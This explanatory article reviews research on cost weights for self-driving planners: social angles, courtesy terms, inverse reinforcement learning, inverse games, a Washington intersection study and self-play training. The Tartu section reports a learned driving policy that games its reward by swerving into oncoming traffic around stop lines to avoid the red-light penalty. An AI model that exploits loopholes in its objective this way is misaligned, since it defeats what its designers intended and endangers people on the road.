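Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT brought the idea to wide attention in 2019. Their system estimates another driver's angle from how they move, then uses it to predict what they will do next. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, the team reported that including the angle cut prediction errors by 25 per cent, validated on 92 merges by human drivers. They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they were joining. This is good evidence that drivers differ in ways that a model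 of pure self-interest doesn't capture, but weaker evidence about what angle a self-driving car should have, because better predictions don't show which behaviour is best.

The crossing game illustrates how the angle can change the outcome. Suppose w is 1.5 and the other driver is selfish, so they always go. A selfish ego vehicle also goes, and they crash. At 45°, the ego vehicle counts both cars' losses, so it yields, because the total loss is 2 if it yields and 3 if they crash. Altruism prevents the crash, but the ego vehicle loses 2 instead of 1.5, while the other driver loses nothing.

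With w above 2, altruism does not determine who goes first. If the other car yields, even a completely altruistic ego vehicle should go, because the other driver's cost is 2 if the ego vehicle goes and 3 if both cars wait. Both equilibria therefore remain at every angle from 0° to 90°. The angle can determine the order only if the ego vehicle commits first. The ego vehicle then compares the cost of going, 2 sin φ, with the cost of yielding, 2 cos φ, and yields above 45°.

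*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises a more basic objection: some costs don't divide neatly into one's own and other people's. Avoiding a collision, for example, benefits both drivers. At φ = 45°, a collision weight w of 1.5 counts twice, once for each car, so when the other car goes, the ego vehicle chooses exactly as a selfish car with a w of 3 would. Someone who watches it yield cannot tell whether it gives weight to the other driver's costs or only a high weight to its own collisions. A designer who raises φ also raises the effective weight on collisions, perhaps without meaning to.

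*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver one set of weights for personal goals and a separate setting for their attitude to others, so two motorway drivers with the same goals can treat a merging car differently. The separate setting makes the model more flexible but adds a number to estimate for every nearby driver.

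Sun, Zhan and colleagues observed in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that as engineers got better at optimising selfish cost functions, cars began to go from too conservative to too aggressive. To counter this, they proposed a courtesy term that measures how much the ego vehicle's behaviour increases another driver's cost. In their simulations, cars with this term left more space when merging in front of a human driver.

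A courtesy term also needs a weight, λ. If the ego vehicle commits first at the crossing, going adds 2 to the other driver's cost and so scores 2λ, while yielding scores 2. The ego vehicle goes if λ is below 1 and yields if it is above 1, so the term has a switch point like any other. The planner also has to assume how much the other driver minds waiting. If the driver is in a hurry and the delay actually adds 6 to their cost, a vehicle with a λ of 0.5 should yield, but a planner that assumes 2 will go.

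*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the angle to weight a courtesy term against the car's own costs, and caps the angle at 45°. *RACE-SM* (2024) includes the angle in the reward function of a policy that learns to join a motorway. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that people vary so much in their altruism that it is better to rely on the autonomous cars to steer traffic towards outcomes that are good for everyone.

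There is some public support for giving weight to others. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans everyday traffic situations and asked how a self-driving car should position itself among other road users. The respondents were willing to accept some risk themselves for other people's benefit. This result doesn't show how they would feel in a car that gives way at every junction to drivers who have learned that it will.

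## Can the right weights be read from human driving?

Drivers decide how much delay to accept to give a cyclist more room whenever they wait or pull out. A designer, who cannot look up the right trade-off, could record people who drive well and search for the weights that would make a planner drive as they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works back from behaviour to the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 gave two reasons for studying it: to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions that would make software behave well.

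### Working backwards from choices

In the earlier cyclist example, a driver who waits 8 seconds behaves like a planner whose closeness weight is more than four times its delay weight. If the same driver overtakes where waiting would take 16 seconds, the closeness weight must be less than eight times the delay weight. Choices on roads with waits of 10 or 12 seconds would narrow this range.

Real drivers are less consistent than this, so a common method called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives each plan a probability:

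P(plan) = exp(−J(plan)) / sum of exp(−J) over all available plans

With a delay weight of 1 and a closeness weight of 5, the total cost is 8 for waiting and 10 for overtaking, and the modelled driver waits 88 per cent of the time. If both weights are divided by ten, the driver waits 55 per cent of the time. Scaling all the weights together keeps the ratios between them, so it doesn't change what the driver prefers, only how consistently the driver acts on that preference.

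*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains that the fit adjusts the weights until the modelled drivers incur, on average, as much of each cost term as the recorded drivers did. For example, if the modelled drivers pass cyclists more closely than the recorded drivers did, the fit raises the closeness weight. But if every plan open to the recorded drivers has the same closeness, the averages match at any closeness weight, so the recording doesn't show what the weight should be. A weight is identifiable if recorded driving can determine its value, because other values would fit worse.

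Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fitted weights for small indoor vehicles, similar to powered wheelchairs, using 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people who chatted as they rode. The drivers were nearly always cruising, but a planner also has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. A fit without slow driving would not have penalized standing still, so the researchers took a quarter of their 900 samples from moments when the speed was below 0.6 m/s.

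More varied recordings leave some problems unsolved. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, and that a fitted reward can absorb whatever the model leaves out, including the driver's beliefs. For example, if a driver passes close to a cyclist they never saw, the fitted reward would give closeness a low weight.

### Fitting planners to recordings

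The Chinese company Baidu used a version of this method for its Apollo driving system. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that hand tuning had become slow because engineers needed thousands of driving scenarios to judge one set of parameters. They started with more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and removed the stretches with no obstacles or changes of speed. For each remaining moment, software generated random trajectories that the car could have followed, and a learning algorithm adjusted the reward function so that the human's trajectory scored higher than the random ones.

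The algorithm compared trajectories only with others from the same moment. Trajectories on a clear motorway are all fast and those in a traffic jam are all slow, so pooling them would have confused differences in traffic conditions with differences between good and bad driving.

The resulting planner had no collisions in more than 3,400 simulated test cases, and by late July 2018 it had driven over 25,000 miles on real roads. The simulations compared its reward function with another learned one, which also led to no collisions, but not with a hand-tuned one, so they can't show whether the planner drove better than it would have with an engineer's weights. The reward function was a small neural network with 21 inputs, so it had no single closeness weight for an engineer to read or change.

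A smaller experiment at BMW shows how loosely a recording can determine the weights. Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024), in *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, recorded a person driving through bends on a test track, then fitted the five weights of a lane-keeping planner to the recording. They tried three search methods, all starting from the same hand-tuned weights. The error is the sum of squared deviations from the recorded drive:

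| | Weight on sideways position | Weight on heading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned start | 3.44 | 0.54 | 34.9 |
| Gradient descent | 9.59 | 0.54 | 29.6 |
| Kalman filter | 0.76 | 0.11 | 32.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.93 | 1.64 | 28.2 |

All three methods improved on the hand-tuned weights, and their errors differ by less than 14 per cent. Yet the highest weight on sideways position is almost 13 times the lowest. The ratio of the position weight to the heading weight also ranges from 2.4 to 18, so the sets differ in more than overall scale. Wu and colleagues assumed that a unique best set of weights existed, but their searches ended in different local optima. A designer who had run only one method would not have known that very different weights fit almost as well.

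Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, learned the weights together with a forecast of other road users' movements. A neural network predicts where everyone will go, and a planner uses the forecast to optimise the ego vehicle's trajectory. The training software compares this trajectory with the human driver's, then traces the error back through the planner's calculations to find how a small change in each weight would reduce it. The team trained the system on 113,622 seven-second extracts from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded city driving.

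The learned weights did better than the team's hand-tuned ones. The average distance from the human driver's trajectory fell from 1.83 to 1.58 metres, and failures, meaning collisions or leaving the route, fell from 13 to 5 in 100 closed-loop tests. The drop in failures could be partly luck. The other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did, so the tests involved no negotiation.

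The team fixed the weights for safety and red lights at 10, so that these two terms would work as constraints, and learned only the other seven from the data. The relative importance of safety still changed. This planner multiplies each term by its weight before squaring it, so halving a weight quarters the penalty. The speed weight fell from 0.1 to 0.055 and the lane-position weight from 0.5 to 0.31, which made the safety penalty about 3.3 times as heavy relative to speed and 2.6 times as heavy relative to lane position. Some of the improvement may have come from this shift, which an engineer could also have made by raising the safety weight.

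Huang and colleagues warn that the learned weights may not reflect what drivers value. The cost terms have different scales, and training adjusts the weights partly to balance those scales so that the optimiser works well. The team also considers the weights unsuitable for other planners.

Morales and Ferreri changed several weights after fitting them. Their fit compared possible movements at single moments, so it missed problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning on the spot. They also added safety rules that no weight can override. A vehicle makes a movement only if it could still brake to a stop afterwards without touching anything.

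Another remedy is to train on more than human behaviour. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a planner that learns its costs from expert driving and from separate information about which trajectories risk a collision or leave the road. The designer then has to decide how each kind of information should affect the ranking of trajectories.

### When the other driver is part of the explanation

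The methods so far infer weights from one driver's choices and take everyone else's movements as given. At a junction, this can produce a badly wrong weight. Suppose a recording of the earlier crossing game shows one driver going and the other yielding. If we assume that the other car would have kept moving, then going meant a crash, with cost w, while yielding had a cost of 2. The driver's choice to go would imply that w is below 2, as if they preferred a crash to a short delay, when in fact they expected the other car to stop.

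An inverse game avoids this mistake by explaining all the drivers' choices together. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) defines the task as finding weights for each player that make the recorded actions consistent with an equilibrium. Because the other car yielded, going was a best response whatever the value of w.

Only the yielding driver's choice provides information about w. Yielding is a best response for any w of at least 2, so values of 10 and 1,000 explain the recording equally well. More recordings of one car going and the other yielding would not narrow this range. Which car crosses first may also not reflect the weights, because the game has more than one equilibrium.

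Inverse games also need more computation than ordinary inverse methods. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) explains that they have to solve a game to test each guess at the weights, rather than a planning problem for one driver. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) shows that this approach can work even when the recorded trajectories are noisy and incomplete.

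Much of the evidence comes from simulated drivers whose true costs the researchers know. In *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025), three vehicles meet at a junction without signals. With 100 demonstrations, the average error in the reconstructed trajectories was 0.10, close to the 0.07 obtained from the drivers' exact policies. With 20 demonstrations, it rose to 0.47. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) recovered costs that also worked on real robots with slightly different dynamics, but it leaves when the costs are identifiable to future work.

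Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, used recordings of people driving through two American junctions without signals. They modelled the driving as a potential game, an easier type of game in which a single function tracks every driver's gains and losses. The game has four shared weights, for reaching the goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety. All four started at 1 and were between 0.991 and 1.019 after training on thousands of scenes.

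Chen and colleagues explain that they had already scaled the cost terms to similar sizes, so the starting weights were close to the best balance. That may be right, but the weights would also stay near their starting values if changing them made little difference to the fit. Training from several different sets of starting weights would help distinguish the two explanations. If the weights returned to 1 each time, the recordings would be determining them.

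The model also gives each driver an individual safety weight, which did vary. Faster drivers tended to have lower weights, as expected if the weight measures caution. But the network assigns the weight using the previous second of driving, and the comparison uses speeds from that same second, so the weight may partly reflect speed itself. Individual weights do improve prediction. Without them, the error in a car's position after three seconds rose from 0.37 to 0.41 metres at one junction and from 0.37 to 0.47 metres at the other.

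### A game fitted to 819 vehicles

The most detailed test of what recordings can determine comes from Washington, D.C. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, used video of four intersections in the evening rush hour, three of them with traffic lights. They were building a model of human drivers for traffic simulation, but its cost function closely resembles a planner's. Each driver has penalties for

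- differing from a desired speed;
- straying from the lane or nearing the edge of the road;
- accelerating, braking and turning hard;
- following the car ahead too closely;
- being on course for a near-collision with crossing traffic;
- touching another vehicle;
- ending up away from the destination, or with the wrong speed or heading there.

The team fitted ten parameters for each vehicle: eight weights, the desired speed and a delay in perceiving other vehicles. It fixed everything else by hand, including the weight on touching another vehicle. The conflict and following weights and the delay apply only near other traffic, so they kept default values for vehicles with no partner within 20 metres.

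To fit a vehicle, the software tries values for its ten parameters, solves the game for everyone in the scene and measures how far the simulated vehicles are from the real ones at each moment. A car that takes the right path one second late has an error of about the distance it travels in a second. The software tries 28 sets of values for each vehicle, choosing most of them from earlier results. It then fits each vehicle a second time, because the parameters of the vehicles it interacts with have changed.

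The fitted game reproduced the paths of the 819 vehicles with an average error of 1.00 metre. SUMO, a traffic simulator based on driving rules, had an average error of 1.46 metres after the same kind of fitting. Removing the interaction terms made the game fit vehicles near other traffic significantly worse, raising the error from 0.88 to 1.03 metres, so the recordings contain evidence that drivers respond to each other.

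### Which parameters the recordings determined

A good fit does not show that each fitted value is right. Khakpour and colleagues checked this on 120 of the vehicles by moving one parameter at a time through nine values across its range and solving the game again for each. They counted a parameter as not identifiable for a vehicle if moving it in either direction did not raise the error by 5 centimetres or 5 per cent, whichever was larger. They tested the interaction parameters only on vehicles to which they applied.

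| Parameter | Vehicles tested | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on desired speed | 120 | 0% |
| Weight on reaching the destination | 120 | 5% |
| Weight on accelerating and braking | 120 | 6% |
| Weight on the gap to the car ahead | 28 | 21% |
| Weight on final speed | 120 | 23% |
| Desired speed | 120 | 37% |
| Weight on sideways acceleration | 120 | 50% |
| Perception delay | 68 | 50% |
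| Weight on predicted conflicts | 55 | 71% |
| Weight on final heading | 120 | 96% |

The final-heading weight had the worst result, but this hardly matters because the lane penalty already points the car in the right direction. The conflict weight is more worrying because, for a typical vehicle, raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the position error by less than a centimetre.

The formula for the conflict penalty explains why:

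conflict penalty = (w/6) × sum of exp(−d²/18)

The predicted distance in metres between two vehicles, if both keep their present speed and direction, is d. The formula adds up the values for 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead. If d is zero at all three times, the penalty reaches its maximum of w/2. At 3 metres it is 61 per cent of the maximum, at 9 metres about 1 per cent, and at 13 metres less than 0.01 per cent. In the recordings, the median predicted distance between crossing vehicles was 9 to 13 metres, so the penalty was close to zero at almost any weight.

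Measuring how close the vehicles came and how much time separated them at the crossing point helped a little. With these measures, the conflict weight affected the result for 53 per cent of the vehicles, but only 11 per cent had a clear best value.

This makes one of the study's findings hard to interpret. Among vehicles going straight, the median fitted conflict weight was 199 at the intersection without lights and 68 at those with lights. Most of the recordings don't contain enough information to distinguish these two values, though drivers may well be more careful where no signal protects them. Khakpour and colleagues call such differences descriptive because the groups without lights are small.

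The test probably makes the weights look more identifiable than they are, because it holds the other nine parameters fixed. In a real fit, those parameters could change to compensate for a wrong value.

### The conflict weight in near-crashes

Khakpour and colleagues then built situations in which the conflict penalty would matter. They took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time, so that the two would reach the same point within 2 seconds of each other. This gave 93 scenarios, much tighter than anything in the recordings. The game controlled both vehicles and replanned every half-second. The other parameters stayed at the average for each type of driver, while the conflict weight varied:

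| Conflict weight | Scenarios with a collision | Median peak braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 2.54 m/s² |
| 31.6 | 47% | 2.60 m/s² |
| 100 | 43% | 2.51 m/s² |
| 316 | 28% | 2.29 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 12% | 1.86 m/s² |

A weight that barely affected the fit to ordinary driving changed the collision rate by a factor of four. With the weight at 1,000, the vehicles also braked less hard because they began adjusting earlier. Most of the improvement came above 100, so a designer who had tried only 10, 31.6 and 100 might have concluded that the weight had little effect here too.

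Even at 1,000, about 11 of the 93 scenarios ended in a collision. The model has a separate penalty for contact, but it is soft and has a maximum, so driving through another vehicle can carry a smaller penalty than stopping for it. By the published formula, complete overlap with another vehicle adds a penalty of about 405 per second. Travelling 7 m/s below the target speed adds 735 per second for a driver with a speed weight of 30, which is well within the range the search allowed.

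The shape of the contact penalty also suited crossing traffic poorly. The penalty begins at an ellipse that extends 1.8 metres to either side of each vehicle's centre. Two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide that meet at right angles can overlap when the centre of one is as much as 3.15 metres to the side of the other's. One driver's cost function may then contain no penalty for a collision already under way.

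The team replaced the ellipse with a box based on the two vehicles' outlines plus a 25-centimetre margin, and multiplied the contact weight by 100. With the conflict weight at 1,000 and a high weight on sideways acceleration, no scenario ended in a collision. In the hardest scenario, a vehicle braked at the model's limit of 6 m/s². The researchers changed the shape and the contact weight together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the new barrier would have prevented collisions with a low conflict weight.

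Ordinary driving provides little information about the weights that govern near-crashes, because competent drivers act early enough to avoid them. Recording more of the same traffic would add many crossings at 9 to 13 metres and few at 3. The problem could get worse if the designer copied only the most careful drivers.

The Washington study is limited evidence of how large this effect would be in a self-driving car. It tested a traffic simulation model in 93 scenarios that the researchers built from 12 pairs of vehicles. Raising the conflict weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced collisions for 10 of the 12 pairs. Even if the 93 scenarios had been independent, zero collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Nobody knows how often real drivers would have crashed in these scenarios, so the experiment can't show which conflict weight is most realistic. The fitting problem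 extends beyond this study, since any penalty that is nearly zero throughout a recording will be hard to fit.

Khakpour and colleagues plan to use recordings with closer conflicts. These should make the conflict weight easier to identify, but they bring back the problem of beliefs. Many near-crashes happen because someone looked away or misjudged a speed. A fit that leaves out the mistake could give that driver a low conflict weight, and a planner using that weight would accept by design a risk that the driver took by mistake.

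### Safer weights that fitted better

In Washington, weights chosen for safety made the simulated drivers more realistic. Setting the conflict weight to 1,000 and the sideways-acceleration weight to 100 for every vehicle reduced the error on drivers left out of the fitting by 0.19 metres when the model was given where and when they would finish. In a larger test on all 819 vehicles, where the model was not given the end point, the error fell from 7.45 to 7.29 metres.

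The gains are small, but they show that safer settings need not fit worse. They also suggest that averaging the fitted values was a poor way to choose these two weights. When a weight hardly affects the error, the search can return almost any value for it, and an average of such values means little. The team changed both weights at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

The recordings contained information about the sideways-acceleration weight that the fit did not capture. That weight affects how smoothly a car turns more than where it goes, so comparing positions reveals little about it. Khakpour and colleagues compared sideways acceleration instead. Real turning vehicles had a median peak of 1.59 m/s². Simulated ones had peaks of 4.05 m/s² at a weight of 0.1 and 1.89 m/s² at a weight of 100, so the higher weight matched human driving more closely.

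The fitted game also predicted new drivers well, despite its uncertain conflict weight. The team gave each new vehicle the average parameters for its type of turn and intersection, then compared the game with four other models. In the cross-validation below, the models predicted each vehicle without using its own scene in the fit. The errors, in metres, are for predictions that used only the vehicle's starting state and route:

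| Model | 96 held-out vehicles | Cross-validation on 819 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.42 | 7.45 |
| Same costs, fixed forecasts of other cars | 7.79 | 7.78 |
| Same costs, all drivers minimise the total | 7.91 | 7.77 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.03 | 8.38 |
| SUMO | 11.69 | 11.06 |

The comparison with fixed forecasts is the most informative because the two models differ only in whether drivers anticipate each other's responses. In the cross-validation, the game model's error was lower by 0.47 metres for vehicles with others nearby and by 0.07 metres for the rest, as expected if anticipation is the reason. The inverse reinforcement learning model differed in several other ways, including using a single reward function for every driver, so its larger error can't be attributed to the lack of a game.

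The game's lead disappeared when the models were also given each vehicle's final position. All five then had average errors between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, with no significant difference. Errors of 7 metres are also large for a planner deciding whether to pull out. However, about 90 per cent of the squared error was in timing along the path, and the recordings did not include the traffic lights' phases.

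A model can therefore predict ordinary traffic well with almost any conflict weight, since ordinary traffic seldom depends on it, but a planner needs a suitable value for the rare moments when the weight matters. Khakpour and colleagues recommend fitting the parameters that can be identified from recordings and setting the conflict and sideways-acceleration weights from targets for safety and comfort, which the designer still has to choose.

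### Whose driving to copy

Weights differ between drivers even when the recordings determine them well, and the average weights may not match any real driver. In Washington, simulated vehicles with the average parameters for their group travelled at 3.72 m/s when the end point was unknown, compared with 3.20 m/s for the real vehicles. The simulated speeds also had only 81 per cent of the real spread. When each vehicle instead received all the parameters of one randomly chosen driver from its group, the average speed was 3.00 m/s.

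Morales and Ferreri found a similar problem within single pairs of drivers. The pairs switched every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and riding side by side, about 1.4 metres apart. Their planner's cost function has only one preferred distance, so the automated vehicles settled at about 1.16 metres, between the two. No choice of weights would have reproduced the switching, because the cost function has no term for it.

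The planner was arguably better because it drove less like a person. Its purpose was to let two passengers talk, and in simulation it kept them in a good position for conversation 81 to 92 per cent of the time in a clear corridor, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for the human drivers. A designer who judged the planner only by how closely it matched human driving would have counted this difference as an error.

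## What happens when agents train against each other under hand-set rewards?

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few near-crashes, so designers can learn little from them about the weights that matter in a near-crash. A simulator can produce as many as a designer wants, provided it has a way to control the other cars. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control them. The designer then needs neither recordings nor a model of other drivers, but any mistake in the hand-set reward affects the surrounding traffic as well as the ego vehicle.

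### How self-play works

Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator places cars at random on a map and gives each one a destination.
2. The same policy chooses an action for every car, using only what that car can observe.
3. The reward function scores each car separately, so a car that cuts in earns its own progress and loses nothing for the delay it causes behind.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that earned more than expected, and every car starts the next round with a slightly better driver.

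At first the cars crash constantly. As the policy improves, the traffic around each car improves too, and the problems get harder without anyone writing new scenarios. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an "automatic curriculum".

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. But *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Drivers also have to coordinate, and several conventions can work equally well, such as keeping left or keeping right. Copies of a policy that train together only need to share a convention with each other, not with human drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive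 in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### One policy, many drivers

Reward conditioning makes copies of the same policy drive differently. In Gigaflow, Apple's self-play simulator, each driver gets its own random reward coefficients at the start of an episode. The simulator uses them to score the driver, and the policy receives them as an input. Drivers don't see each other's coefficients, so they can't tell whether a car approaching a red light will stop, and they have to be ready for either.

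The reward has nine terms, of which the one for lane keeping has two parts:

| What the term rewards or penalises | Coefficient in training | Coefficient in the long safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | 1 | 1 |
| Collision (plus 0.1 per m/s of speed) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk, per time step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
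| Pointing along the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Keeping near the lane centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Reversing, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Moving forward, per second | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Time spent moving, per second | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

Three more numbers vary between drivers: how close a car must come to a goal, how far from the lane centre it prefers to drive, and how heavily speed counts when it drives the wrong way. After training, a user can set the driving style by giving the policy one set of values, such as those in the right-hand column.

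Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested which of these numbers change the driving most. They drew 200 random sets, ran each through several scenes, grouped the resulting trajectories and ranked the numbers by how well they predicted the group. The preferred position in the lane came first, followed by the distance at which a goal counts as reached. The next four were the coefficients on lane centring, comfort, lane direction and wrong-way speed. The collision coefficient was not in the top six, as one would expect from the Washington recordings.

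The team also made design decisions that the coefficients don't capture. Gigaflow discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so waiting 10 seconds for a goal worth 1 point loses about 0.03 points, and waiting a minute loses about 0.18. A driver with a red-light coefficient of 0.1 would wait through a 10-second light but run a one-minute light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds in training, so that drivers with a high coefficient would never gain by running them. They report that the policy still handled much longer lights in tests.

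They also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned from having to avoid these drivers, but not from their own trajectories.

### What Gigaflow achieved

A full training run covers about 9,500 years of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run under $8,000.

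Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, while the best hand-designed drivers scored 90, 94 and 83. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8, against an earlier best of 92.2. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenarios, against 4.59 per cent for the best earlier policy that imitated human drivers. The team reviewed all 187 Waymax collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

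These are strong results for a policy that never saw human driving, but some are weaker evidence than others. The policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the test maps were not entirely new to it. The nuPlan margin is small, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* shows that a rule-based planner can score 92 on nuPlan by following its lane and checking for collisions, so the benchmark hardly tests negotiation. The policy scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely it resembles human driving, compared with 0.72 for recorded humans. All the tests were simulations that gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles directly rather than through sensors.

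Gigaflow also uses the same motion model for everyone, so its pedestrians and cyclists are in effect small vehicles. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, goals and rewards. That should make the traffic more varied, but the designer must set a separate reward for each type of road user.

### How random weights changed driving in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach on a smaller scale. The policy they studied most closely trained on 57 years of simulated driving and has about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. They recorded how drivers with different coefficients behaved during the last tenth of training.

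Some coefficients worked as intended. Cars rewarded for driving 20 centimetres from the lane centre drove about that far from it. But raising the off-road coefficient above about 0.25 made no further difference. Each driver's coefficient was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so about three quarters of drivers avoided the road edge equally well.

The collision coefficient, also drawn evenly between 0 and 1, had a strong effect at the bottom of its range. By chance, 19 per cent of pairs should include at least one car with a coefficient below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49 per cent of collisions. Separating the pairs in which both cars had a low coefficient gives these rates:

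| Cars with a collision coefficient below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate relative to pairs with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 12.7 |

These drivers crash because of the penalty formula. In Tartu, the coefficient multiplies the whole penalty, so a driver with a coefficient below 0.1 loses less than 0.2 points in a crash at 10 m/s but earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. Gigaflow's formula is similar but produces a very different population of bad drivers, because the coefficient doesn't change the speed part of the penalty. Even the most reckless Gigaflow driver loses 1 point in the same crash.

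The table may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a collision ends the run only for cars with a coefficient of at least 0.5. Reckless drivers, whose coefficients are lower, stay on the road and can crash again.

Even so, a careful driver's own coefficient gave little protection when the other car's coefficient was low. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. An engineer who kept raising the ego vehicle's collision weight would run into the same limit.

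### Missing and badly defined terms

Other failures in Tartu would have persisted at any value of the relevant weight, because the training simulator and CARLA defined running a red light differently. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 cases in which CARLA recorded their policy running a red light. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training simulator penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red, while CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

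The remaining 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, were deliberate in the sense that they earned more reward. The simulator drew each stop line only across the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and round the end of the line. These tests already used the highest red-light coefficient from training. Raising it further would increase the penalty for crossing the line but would not penalise the detour. A heavier penalty for driving against the traffic might discourage the detour, but it would also discourage passing a parked van. Sisask and colleagues propose changing the term itself to penalise a car for driving through the junction while its light is red.

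Agents do not always exploit a loophole. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and the penalty for running them in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights.

The reward had no term for yielding at stop lines, because the Tartu map uses one kind of line for both stop and give-way signs and the researchers did not want cars to stop at every give-way sign. To test whether cars learned to yield anyway, they set up 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. None of the pairs collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car yielded in only one scene.

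The copies of the policy had therefore settled on an order of crossing that ignored the signs, one of several equilibria possible at such a junction. This order works as long as both drivers follow it. A human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, but the policy driving that car might predict that the human will wait.

At stop signs in CARLA, the same policy usually stopped only if it had to avoid somebody. Of its 117 violations, 62 per cent happened when there was no other vehicle to interact with. In another 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. The remaining 14 per cent created dangerous situations.

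The policy also behaved inconsistently towards pedestrians, and nothing in the reward covered giving way to them. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and passed in front of them in 15 per cent.

The agents learned to follow some traffic rules that had no reward of their own. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car began in the wrong lane for its turn, it moved to the correct lane, although it did so only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns.

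Some missing terms are harder to add than others. A penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian is fairly easy to write. But Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to tell whether a car yielded at a stop line, because a car that never slows down may have had no one to yield to. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers.

### Good drivers among their own copies

A policy that trains only with copies of itself may depend on how those copies drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests this with BehaviorBench, a benchmark that keeps the scenes the same and changes what controls the other cars. The researchers selected 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings for features such as crossing paths, close calls and dense traffic, and drew another 1,000 at random.

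They trained a policy by self-play for 100 billion steps with a simple reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the share of scenes in which this policy caused a collision:

| Who drives the other cars | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Reward-conditioned policy, aggressive | 0.9% | 0.8% |
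| Reward-conditioned policy, normal | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| SMART, which imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Reward-conditioned policy, cautious | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Recorded humans, who cannot react | 21.2% | 9.5% |

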